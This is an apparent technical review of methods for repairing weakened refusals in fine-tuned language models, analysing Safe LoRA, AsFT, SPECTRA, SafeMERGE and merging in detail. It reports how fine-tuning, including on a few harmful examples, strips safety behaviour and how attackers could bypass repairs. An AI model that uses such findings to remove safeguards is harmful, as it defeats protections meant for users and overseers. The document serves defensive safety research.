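# Repairing the safety of fine-tuned language models without safety data or further training

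## Why fine-tuning weakens refusals, and which repairs need no data or training

Developers train a large language model in several stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from billions of words of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not consistently follow or refuse instructions. Developers then train it on example conversations and ratings of answers to produce the aligned model, which usually has "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. The aligned model follows most instructions and refuses harmful ones, such as a request for a plan to rob a bank.

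Many organisations adapt an aligned model to their own work by training it a little more on their own examples. This fine-tuning often weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the examples contain nothing harmful. One family of repairs tries to restore the refusals using only the models' weights or a change to the prompt, without collecting harmful requests or training the model further.

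Papers in this field often use "base model" to mean the checkpoint that was fine-tuned, which is usually the aligned model. Readers therefore have to check whether a paper means the aligned model or the pretrained model it was built from.

### What fine-tuning changes

In supervised fine-tuning the user supplies examples, each with a system prompt s, a message u and the wanted answer a. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the task as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

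Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model. Training makes each wanted answer more probable, given the prompt before it. Nothing in the sum refers to harmful requests. If a weight change helps with the wanted answers and happens to spoil a refusal, the sum does not go up.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Users with modest hardware mostly choose LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less memory and was introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ of the aligned model, with d rows and k columns, and trains two thin matrices beside it. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product is the update, ΔW = BA, so for an input x the layer computes W₀x + BAx, with a constant scaling factor on the second term. The rank r caps the number of independent directions in which the update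 can change the layer's output. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the aligned model.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ and run the model at its original speed, or subtract it again to recover the aligned matrix. LoRA is convenient to repair because the whole change to each matrix is one known product, which anyone who has it can inspect, scale down or correct one matrix at a time.

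### Attack success rate and utility

Experiments on these repairs report attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of answers that a judge marks unsafe. The judge is usually another language model, though some studies only search the answer for stock refusal phrases. Utility is performance on the task the user fine-tuned for, such as the share of maths problems solved. Both measures are needed to evaluate a repair, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

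Papers use several names for the first quantity and measure it in different ways. The "harmfulness rate" of Qi and colleagues counts only answers that GPT-4, as judge, gave the worst score on a five-point scale. Later work reports "harmful compliance" or a "harmful score" using other judges and prompts, so a rate of 20% in one paper may mean something quite different in another.

### When harmless data does the damage

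This line of research began in 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on small sets of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tested both models on 330 other harmful instructions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten examples cost under 20 cents and raised its rate to 88.8%.

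They also fine-tuned the models on harmless data. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it somewhat less for both.

Later work suggests that the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data varies. The broadest survey, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), covers 138 versions of eight models, all fine-tuned only on harmless data. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. The type of data mattered a good deal. When seven of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, three times each per dataset, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Fine-tuning on school maths problems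 (the GSM8K dataset) or medical exam questions mostly did not weaken refusals, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

A plausible explanation is that general instruction data trains a model to answer whatever it is asked, while a narrow task leaves most of its behavior unchanged. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training on ordinary harmless data damaged safety only modestly, while training on answers to harmless questions that the model had tended to refuse damaged it far more.

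The fine-tuning method, the amount of data and the learning rate also affect how much refusals weaken. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%, whereas LoRA lowered it to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, the rate after LoRA was 44.8%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) used harmless examples selected because they damage safety, and reports that harmfulness climbs to a plateau once the learning rate passes 5 × 10⁻⁵. It suggests a lower learning rate as a simple precaution, which is probably the first thing to try if the fine-tuning can still be rerun.

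Not every study fits the split between instruction data and task data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found substantial safety losses in two models after LoRA training on GSM8K. One of those models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept its refusals after training on GSM8K in experiments by Cao and colleagues. The two studies used different training recipes and tests, and nobody has yet identified the cause of the disagreement.

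Harmless fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after ordinary LoRA training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-3-4B's share of harmful answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on GSM8K, but Llama-3.2-1B's rose from 9.4% to 17.1% after training on yes/no reading questions.

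Some of this variation comes from how safety is measured. One of the Canadian group's models, trained on multiple-choice science questions, began to answer safety prompts with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of those letters unsafe. Their Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K became safer on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had already found surprising variance in safety scores after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. In the 138-model survey, even runs that differed only in their random seed varied in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

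So the kind of data is at best a rough guide to how much safety a model will lose, and a user has to measure each fine-tuned model before deciding that it needs repair. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes the effect of harmless data as varying across datasets and settings, so its experiments mix harmful examples into the training data to reduce safety reliably. Other tests of repairs do the same. A good score in such a test is evidence that a repair works after training on poisoned data, but that result may not carry over to the milder damage that most users face.

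### Are the refusals erased or masked?

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, but tested neither. The first was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The second was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, in which training a model to be more helpful pushes it to answer every request. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adopts the first explanation and takes its remedies from continual learning, which studies how to train networks on a sequence of tasks without such forgetting.

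*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations from recent work for why refusals are so easy to dislodge: safety training may shape only the first few tokens of an answer, or affect only a small fraction of the weights; the much larger amount of pre-training may pull the model back toward its earlier behaviour; fine-tuning data that resembles the safety training data may override the safety training; or the aligned model may occupy a "safe basin", a region of weight space that further training can push it out of. Several of these could be true together. For someone planning a repair, it matters more whether the model has lost the ability to refuse or still has it but no longer uses it.

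Cao and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, fitted so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. They fitted the probes on each aligned model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, which is the fixed markup between the request and the model's answer.

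At the end of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But at the end of the template, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. At that position, the harmful requests that a model answered had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

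This is good evidence that fine-tuned models still register harm, but it does not show that the refusal mechanism survives. A probe detects information whether or not the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues point out that harmfulness is already readable in base models, which have had no safety training. The separation at the end of the request was also weaker, with a median of 84%, on requests from sources the probes were not trained on.

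Guo and colleagues forced fine-tuned models to begin their answers with an apology, without changing the weights. In a Llama model that had received extra safety training on 10,000 examples before fine-tuning on harmless data, this reduced the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version that had received only 256 safety examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%.

They also copied the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model and recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This result is largely expected, because the model computes the first word of its answer directly from those activations, so replacing them nearly amounts to replacing the answer. Their measurements of earlier layers are more informative. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rises through the network, but a signal for compliance rises sooner and ends higher.

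Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, reached a similar view of reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of thought. Three safety prompts reduced harmful answers from two such models, in the best case from 29% to 1% on one benchmark, though maths scores fell by 5 to 13 points. Pruning the neurons most tied to reasoning also brought back refusals, but pruning random neurons did not.

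Together, these studies suggest that light fine-tuning masks refusals rather than erasing them. The evidence for masking is weaker when there is more training. Guo and colleagues found that after full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, and they accept that real forgetting had occurred by then.

Prompt-based repairs work only if fine-tuning has masked the model's refusals rather than erased them, because a prompt can only elicit behavior the model still has. Repairs that draw on the aligned model's weights don't depend on masking, because that checkpoint still refuses as it did before fine-tuning. If masking is true, however, a small correction may be enough for these repairs, and it may leave the new skill in place.

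### Two separate questions: data and training

Existing repairs may need safety data, training, both or neither, and a user may be able to meet one requirement but not the other. Papers often blur this distinction by describing a repair as "lightweight" or "without retraining". A method is data-free if it can compute the repair without safety data, meaning harmful prompts with or without model answers. It is training-free if it needs no gradient steps beyond the user's own fine-tuning.

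*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, 2024) repairs a fine-tuned model without safety data or further training by projecting the LoRA update of selected layers onto a subspace computed from the difference between aligned and base weights. Only that computation is data-free. A user who tries several settings and keeps the one with the fewest harmful answers has used safety data to choose the settings.

AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning) needs training but no safety data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, start from the same difference, the alignment difference V, and use it while the fine-tuning is under way. They split each update into a part along V and a remainder, and add a penalty on the remainder to the ordinary task loss:

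L = L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², with C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

C keeps the part of the weight update along V, I − C keeps the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The premise is that updates along V leave safety largely intact, while updates in other directions harm it. Values of λ between 0.1 and 10 worked in the paper's tests, but task accuracy dropped above 10.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on four tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the training data. The average harmful score was 35.5% with plain fine-tuning, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. Average task accuracy was 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%, respectively. The paper's reported gains of 7.60 and 3.44 are AsFT's percentage-point improvements over Safe LoRA in harmful score and accuracy.

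In this formula, if V is a square, invertible matrix, C equals the identity and the penalty vanishes. If V is one long vector of weights, C picks out a single direction among millions. Yang and colleagues found that harmful updates are almost exactly perpendicular to that direction, so the penalty would apply to nearly the whole size of such an update. On that reading, AsFT may work partly by keeping updates small, whatever their direction.

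AsFT counts as training because its penalty must be applied during fine-tuning. Someone who already has a fine-tuned model would have to redo the fine-tuning to use AsFT.

SPECTRA, by contrast, needs data but no training. The method, described in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), takes a "refusal direction" from the aligned model's activations and writes it into the fine-tuned weights with a closed-form calculation. It needs no "domain-specific safety data", as the paper claims, but it does need general harmful and harmless prompts to find the direction.

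The oldest remedy uses both safety data and further training. It mixes safety examples, which are harmful requests answered with refusals, into the fine-tuning data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, the rate after fine-tuning was 19.7%. Adding 1,000 did no better, with a rate of 22.1%.

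### Before, during or after fine-tuning

Defences also differ in when they act, which often determines who can use them. Yang and colleagues sort them into three stages. Before fine-tuning, whoever aligns the model can try to make its safety harder to undo. Vaccine trains the model to keep giving safe answers when its internal states are slightly disturbed, and RepNoise removes the internal representations of harmful content that later training could build on. Neither method can be used by someone who downloads an aligned model and has no way to repeat its safety training.

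AsFT and mixed-in safety examples are applied during fine-tuning, when the user controls the data and the loss. A customer who fine-tunes through a company's interface may control much less. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments of 2023, OpenAI let users change only one training setting, the number of passes over the data.

A defence applied after fine-tuning has to work on the finished model. Safe LoRA, SPECTRA and Antidote edit its weights, and Antidote does this by pruning the parameters it identifies as harmful. SafetyLock leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's activations while it generates an answer. The user can wait to repair the model until a test shows that its refusals have weakened, and can go back to the original fine-tuned model if the repair reduces utility too much.

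## What you must have before you start: checkpoints, control and a test set

Repairing a fine-tuned model takes more than the model itself. Safe LoRA, for example, uses the base weights by default, and some developers now keep those to themselves. Before choosing a method, whoever makes the repair should find out which of these they have:

- the aligned weights, in the exact version that the fine-tuning started from
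- the base weights from which the developer trained that aligned model
- a separable update, meaning a ΔW they can edit apart from the weights beneath it
- a reference model that someone has trained to be unusually safe or deliberately harmful
- harmful prompts, with or without answers
- control over the deployed model, so that they can replace its weights or at least set its system prompt

The separable update is usually the easiest to get. LoRA users normally have B and A in a separate file. If they have merged the update into the model and deleted the file, they can recover ΔW, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the aligned weights from the fine-tuned ones. The same subtraction works after full fine-tuning. Hsu applied Safe LoRA to such a difference in a Llama-2 chat model fully fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and the attack success rate fell from 95.5% to 3.0%.

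### Requirements by method

Few methods need everything on the list. The least demanding repair that edits weights is a weighted average of the aligned and fine-tuned models (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024, *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*). *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) requires much more. It uses V to find the LoRA layers that have drifted furthest from V, then blends them with the matching layers from a safety-tuned reference model. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues also tested RESTA, an older method in which the user trains a deliberately harmful model and subtracts part of the resulting change from the fine-tuned model.

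| Method | Base weights | Aligned weights | Separable update | Reference model | Harmful prompts to compute the repair | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes | Yes | No | No | Model weights |
| AsFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | The fine-tuning run |
| Merging with the aligned model | No | Yes | No | No | No | Model weights |
| SafeMERGE | Yes, or a stand-in | Yes | Yes | Safety-tuned | Yes, with safe answers | Model weights |
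| RESTA | No | Yes | No | Harmful | Yes, with harmful answers | Model weights |
| SPECTRA | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, plus harmless ones | Model weights |
| Safety prompt | No | No | No | No | No | System prompt |

SafeMERGE's merging step needs no training, but it uses a reference model that someone must train first. Djuhera and colleagues, who describe the method as requiring no retraining, trained theirs on 100 to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. The same reference model can serve for every model fine-tuned from the same aligned model, so an organisation with many such models has to train it only once.

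Storage matters more than computing power, which is rarely the obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and Safe LoRA needs two such checkpoints as well as the update. The SafeMERGE merge can run on an ordinary processor, and Hsu kept V on disk and loaded it onto the graphics card one layer at a time.

### Why the base and aligned checkpoints must match

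To compute V, a program subtracts the base weights from the aligned weights one number at a time. Each pair of matrices must therefore have the same shape, but that isn't enough. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B both contain attention matrices of 4096 by 4096, so the program would subtract one from the other without an error, but the result would be meaningless because Meta trained the two models separately.

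A network can produce the same behaviour with its weights in many different arrangements. For example, shuffling the hidden units of one layer, and the inputs of the next layer to match, moves most of the weights in both matrices but leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Separate training runs end up with unrelated arrangements. But when a developer trains an aligned model from a base model, the arrangement carries over, so the difference between the two models' weights is what the training changed.

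Model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their weights, often record this lineage. In DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, a hosting company's copy of one such card, the "base_model" field lists Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. A user can also check the pair by dividing the overall size of V by that of the base matrix, ‖V‖/‖W_base‖. Two unrelated matrices of equal size are nearly perpendicular, so the ratio is near √2, or 1.41. For a true pair it should be far smaller. This check catches an unrelated model but will probably miss a wrong version from the same family.

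### What the alignment difference contains

V contains every change the developer made to the model between the two checkpoints. Hsu describes it as covering both instruction tuning and safety training, which is a fair account of a chat model from 2023. Developers now do much more at this stage. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), post-training taught these two open-weight models to reason at three levels of effort, browse the web, run Python code, call functions that developers define, and use a new chat format with separate channels for reasoning and final answers, as well as to refuse harmful requests.

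If OpenAI had released the base models, V would mix all of this together. It would also leave out part of the models' safety, because OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pre-training data. Any effect of that filtering would be in both checkpoints, so the subtraction would cancel it.

A model released as a base model may also have had some chat-format training. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, trained the special markers of its chat format into the Qwen3.5 base models so that users could fine-tune them more efficiently with LoRA. So V for these models contains less of the chat format than it otherwise would.

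The card for one of them, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, is inconsistent. Qwen calls the model "pre-trained only" but gives its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". The card for the 35-billion-parameter base lists only pre-training. This could be a clerical error, and a user has asked Qwen whether the 9B checkpoint received any instruction or safety training. If it did, V would lack some of the behaviour that a repair is meant to restore.

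### Which developers publish a base model

It is no longer safe to assume that open-source models come with both a base and an aligned version. Hsu wrote in 2024 that most did, and this was true of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models in the Safe LoRA experiments and the Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models that Djuhera and colleagues used.

OpenAI did not release a base model for gpt-oss, according to Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a newsletter article from August 2025. The official model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, lists two models, both already trained on the new chat format. Safe LoRA in its standard form needs a base model, so it cannot repair a fine-tuned gpt-oss model. Other methods that edit weights could lose small corrections to rounding when the repaired model is converted back to its original format, which stores more than 90% of the parameters at about 4.25 bits each.

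For Qwen3.5, released in 2026, Qwen published base models with 0.8, 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The Qwen3.6 collection, last updated in April 2026, has no base models, only two aligned models and a compressed copy of each. A user on Hugging Face, which hosts the files, has opened a thread titled "Base model release".

Using the Qwen3.5 base of the same nominal size with a fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is sound only if Qwen trained the newer model from that checkpoint. Even then, V would include any extra pre-training done in between.

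DeepSeek publishes a base model for V4-Flash alongside the aligned model. DeepSeek puts the base's size at 284 billion parameters, so the base weights alone take up roughly 284 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Hugging Face's automatic counter shows 292 billion parameters for the base but only 158 billion for the aligned model, most likely because the two files pack their weights differently. If so, a user must convert both to a common format before subtracting one from the other.

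According to Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, a vendor's copy of the model card, a new official release has replaced the preview of V4-Flash. Anyone who fine-tuned the new release has to confirm that DeepSeek built it from the published base, then subtract the base from that release, not from the preview.

The Llama and Gemma pairs in these experiments come from older generations. Some later versions or sizes may not have a base checkpoint, so users of newer models have to look up the exact checkpoint.

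### Substitutes for a missing base

A user without the base model can build a stand-in. Hsu fine-tuned a copy of the aligned model on a few harmful examples until it stopped refusing, then computed V from the aligned model and that copy. Safe LoRA gave almost the same harmfulness scores with the stand-in as with Meta's base model across 11 categories of harmful request.

The user knows which model the stand-in came from, and most of the chat format and reasoning cancels out of V because both models have had the same instruction training. But the user now needs a training run and harmful examples with answers, so the repair is neither data-free nor training-free. They also have to create and store a model that answers harmful requests.

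The evidence for the stand-in is narrow because, in that comparison, both the stand-in and the update under repair came from purely harmful training data. The two changes may have been very similar, which would make the repair look easier than it would be after ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data.

The choice of harmful examples also matters. For their RESTA comparison, Djuhera and colleagues trained harmful models on two public datasets, AdvBench and HarmfulQA. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 38.3% of the prompts in DirectHarm, a set of harmful test requests, after training on AdvBench, and to 94.0% after training on HarmfulQA. A stand-in trained on AdvBench would still refuse many harmful requests, so V would capture less of what the repair needs.

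They also tried a safer model as the reference. For Qwen2, they built the subspace once with the base model and once with a model trained on 500 safety examples, and most of the resulting LoRA projections were identical. Using the safety-trained model avoids making a harmful one, but it still requires safety data and training.

Reconstructing the base model from the aligned model does not solve the problem. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025) describes an attempt that used further training and, according to the researcher, recovered the base model's output distribution but not its weights.

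The remaining option is a method that does not use the base model. Farn and colleagues point out that checkpoints from before alignment are not always public, and merging needs only the aligned and fine-tuned models. For a fine-tuned gpt-oss or Qwen3.6 model, merging is probably the first data-free weight repair to try.

### Who applies the repair

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in the strongest position because it holds the weights and can repair every customer's model before putting it into use. A customer who slips harmful examples into the training data cannot opt out of the repair. Tests that mix such examples into harmless data imitate this case. However, Hsu warns that attackers who know how Safe LoRA works may find ways around it.

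Such a company may have less need for a data-free method, because it has the original safety data if it aligned the model itself. Outsiders rarely have that data. Farn and colleagues note that outsiders usually substitute examples of uncertain quality written by other language models.

Data-free repair is most useful to a developer who has downloaded an aligned model, fine-tuned it and found that its refusals have weakened. This developer wants the repair to work and can compare the model before and after. The options depend mainly on which checkpoints the model's maker has published. A developer who fine-tuned through a company's interface without receiving the weights can change only the prompt.

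None of these methods can stop someone who holds a model's weights from removing its refusals. That person can skip the repair or fine-tune the repaired model again, so a low attack success rate after Safe LoRA is not evidence that the weights are safe to publish. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune released models to bypass refusals, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access. Defences built in before release, such as Vaccine and RepNoise, are at least meant to address this problem.

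### Choosing the settings takes safety data

Almost every weight repair has a setting that controls its strength, such as the similarity threshold in Safe LoRA or the weight in a merge. Users normally choose this setting by measuring safety on harmful prompts, even when the repair needs no data.

A published setting was chosen by testing a different model, so it may not suit yours. Hsu found that balancing safety and utility well required projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat but up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A user who applied the Llama 2 setting to Llama 3 would have projected too few layers, and would not have found out without testing on harmful prompts.

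Farn and colleagues chose their merging weight by performance on a validation set. If that set contains only examples of the user's task, the choice needs no safety data. But the weight that is best for the task may fail to restore many refusals, so the user still has to test safety afterwards.

Using the same prompts for tuning and for the final test can inflate a method's safety score. Djuhera and colleagues picked the safest of several reference models, then chose SafeMERGE's threshold and merging weight using DirectHarm scores. DirectHarm is also one of their two main safety tests, so that result probably overstates SafeMERGE's safety somewhat. They don't report using the other test set, HEx-PHI, to choose the threshold or weight. SafeMERGE also had fewer unsafe answers than Safe LoRA on HEx-PHI, in all eight pairings of model and task, so the tuning does not explain its whole advantage.

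A user can avoid this problem by keeping two separate sets of harmful prompts, one for choosing the settings and one to run once at the end. Both should be reasonably large. If the true attack success rate is 10%, a test with 100 prompts has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is too large to choose between settings that differ by two or three points. With 400 prompts, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. AdvBench, HEx-PHI and DirectHarm are all public, so most developers can download enough prompts, though requests specific to their field may be harder to find.

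## Projecting the update onto the alignment difference

Safe LoRA is based on Hsu's hypothesis that fine-tuning weakens refusals when it changes the weights in directions that alignment training did not use. The method edits the updates to the matrices where this seems to have happened and leaves all other updates unchanged. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose to test it partly because it runs after fine-tuning, so they could compare the same LoRA checkpoint with and without the repair.

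### The algorithm

Safe LoRA treats each matrix that has a LoRA update separately. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, the steps are:

1. Subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get V.
2. Build a d by d matrix from V. The exact version is Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The fast version is C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
3. Multiply the update by this matrix to get CΔW (or ĈΔW).
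4. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, which is ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖). The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.
5. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW.

Since CΔW = (CB)A, the program only has to replace B with CB, so the repaired adapter is no larger than the old one.

For an input x, alignment training changed this matrix's output by Vx, and fine-tuning then changed it by ΔWx. Multiplying by C keeps more of the fine-tuning change in the output directions where alignment training made large changes, and less elsewhere. C does not depend on which inputs produce the change.

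Hsu introduced the fast version to save time. On an H100 graphics card, computing C for one matrix took 0.0086 seconds, while computing Ĉ took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long. The saving is small in practice because the repair runs only once, and the exact version would take under two and a half minutes for the 64 matrices adapted in the Llama-2 experiments.

### A worked example

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and alignment training changed it by V = diag(0.4, 0.03), which affects the upper output much more than the lower one. Fine-tuning then added an update ΔW with rows (1, 0) and (3, 0), which changed the lower output three times as much as the upper one.

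The norm of V is √(0.16 + 0.0009) = 0.401. Dividing VVᵀ = diag(0.16, 0.0009) by this gives

C ≈ diag(0.399, 0.0022).

The product CΔW has rows (0.399, 0) and (0.0067, 0). The inner product of ΔW and CΔW is 1 × 0.399 + 3 × 0.0067 = 0.419. The norm of ΔW is √10 = 3.16 and the norm of CΔW is 0.399. The similarity is therefore 0.419 / (3.16 × 0.399) ≈ 0.33.

Hsu used a threshold of 0.35 in one of the main Llama-2 experiments. At that setting, the program would replace this update, reducing its norm from 3.16 to 0.40. The change to the lower output almost disappears, as intended. But the change to the upper output also falls, from 1 to 0.40, even though alignment training changed that output most.

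### C shrinks the update as well as turning it

Hsu presents C as an approximation of the exact projector, but the two matrices have quite different effects. The results below follow from the formulas, but Hsu does not report them.

A true projector leaves the part of an update inside a chosen subspace unchanged and deletes the rest, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. C is not a true projector, because applying it a second time in the example would cut the upper output's change again, from 0.40 to 0.16.

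The singular value decomposition of V splits it into perpendicular output directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. C multiplies the part of the update along direction i by σᵢ²/‖V‖. These factors add up to ‖V‖, so their average over the d output directions is ‖V‖/d. For a square matrix, this average equals the root-mean-square entry of V, which is the typical amount that alignment training changed a single weight.

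That number is small because weights in a model like Llama-2-7B are mostly a few hundredths in size, and alignment training changes them by less than that. C therefore removes well over 90% of the update in an average direction. An update mainly along V's strongest directions would lose less, but even then C multiplies its size by at most σ₁.

The amount of shrinkage also depends on how far alignment training moved the weights. If V had the same directions but were half as large, C and the repaired update would also be half as large, whereas a true projector would not change. There is no obvious reason why a model aligned with smaller weight changes should need its update shrunk more.

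The similarity score has a related problem. With a true projector, the cosine equals the fraction of the update's norm that remains after projection, so a low score means that most of the update lies outside the subspace. With C, the two values differ; in the worked example, the cosine is 0.33 but only 0.13 of the norm remains.

A more extreme case is an update with rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), which changes only the lower output. C would shrink this update by 99.8% without changing its direction, so its similarity is exactly 1 and Safe LoRA would keep it at any threshold below 1. The score is low only when an update mixes directions that C shrinks by different amounts. Real updates mix many directions, so a case this extreme is unlikely, but the score is still not a reliable measure of how far an update departs from V.

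Safe LoRA would also miss an update that completely undid alignment training. In that case, ΔW = −V and the matrix returns to its base weights. A subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite, so a true projector would leave −V unchanged. With C, the similarity in the two-by-two example is 0.997, so the program would again keep the update. Yang and colleagues' premise that updates along V are largely safe cannot hold for this update.

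Fine-tuning on ordinary data is unlikely to retrace alignment training so exactly. But the example shows that Safe LoRA checks which output directions an update uses, not whether the update strengthens or reverses the changes alignment training made in those directions.

### The exact projector often changes nothing

For many matrices, the exact formula cannot do what its name suggests. This result is also derived, and it depends on the shape of V.

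AsFT's penalty uses the same formula and vanishes when V is square and invertible. The reason is that (VᵀV)⁻¹ is then V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, so

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

When V is invertible, its columns span the whole output space, so projecting onto them with Ĉ removes nothing. In the worked example, VᵀV = diag(0.16, 0.0009), its inverse is diag(6.25, 1111), and Ĉ is diag(1, 1). In Safe LoRA, every update then equals its own projection, so every similarity is 1 and the repair does nothing.

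If V has more columns than rows, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula is undefined. The formula gives a projector that removes something only when V has more rows than columns and its columns are linearly independent.

All three shapes occur in practice. In Llama-2-7B, the query and value matrices, two of the matrices in each attention layer, are both 4096 by 4096. In Llama-3-8B, the value matrix has 1024 rows and 4096 columns, so the exact version cannot be applied to it. In Gemma-7B, the query matrix has 4096 rows and 3072 columns, so the formula would project onto three quarters of the output dimensions.

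Hsu nevertheless reports that the exact version worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where every adapted matrix is square. GPT-4 scored harmfulness from 1 (safe) to 5 and rated answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 1 to 10. After fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 4.66. The exact version reduced it to 1.18, with an MT-Bench score of 5.96, and the fast version reduced it to 1.055, with an MT-Bench score of 6.34. On Alpaca, the two versions had nearly the same harmfulness scores, 1.06 and 1.05.

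If Ĉ had been the identity, the score would have stayed at 4.66, so the program must have computed something else. Hsu does not explain this, and there seems to be no published explanation.

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and describes it as relying on the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix and ignores any direction in which the matrix is zero. If alignment training left some output directions unchanged, V lacks full rank, and a pseudoinverse turns Ĉ into a true projector onto the directions that did change. This would happen if the developer had aligned the model with LoRA, for example, but full fine-tuning would rarely leave a direction at exactly zero.

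Numerical error could have much the same effect. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between V's strongest and weakest directions. A ratio of 10,000 in V becomes 100 million in VᵀV, which is more than single-precision arithmetic can resolve with its roughly seven digits. Pseudoinverse routines deal with this by treating very weak directions as zero. For a 4096 by 4096 single-precision matrix, the machine-learning library PyTorch by default drops directions weaker than about 1/2,000 of the strongest. Applied to VᵀV, that cut-off removes every direction of V weaker than about 1/45 of its strongest.

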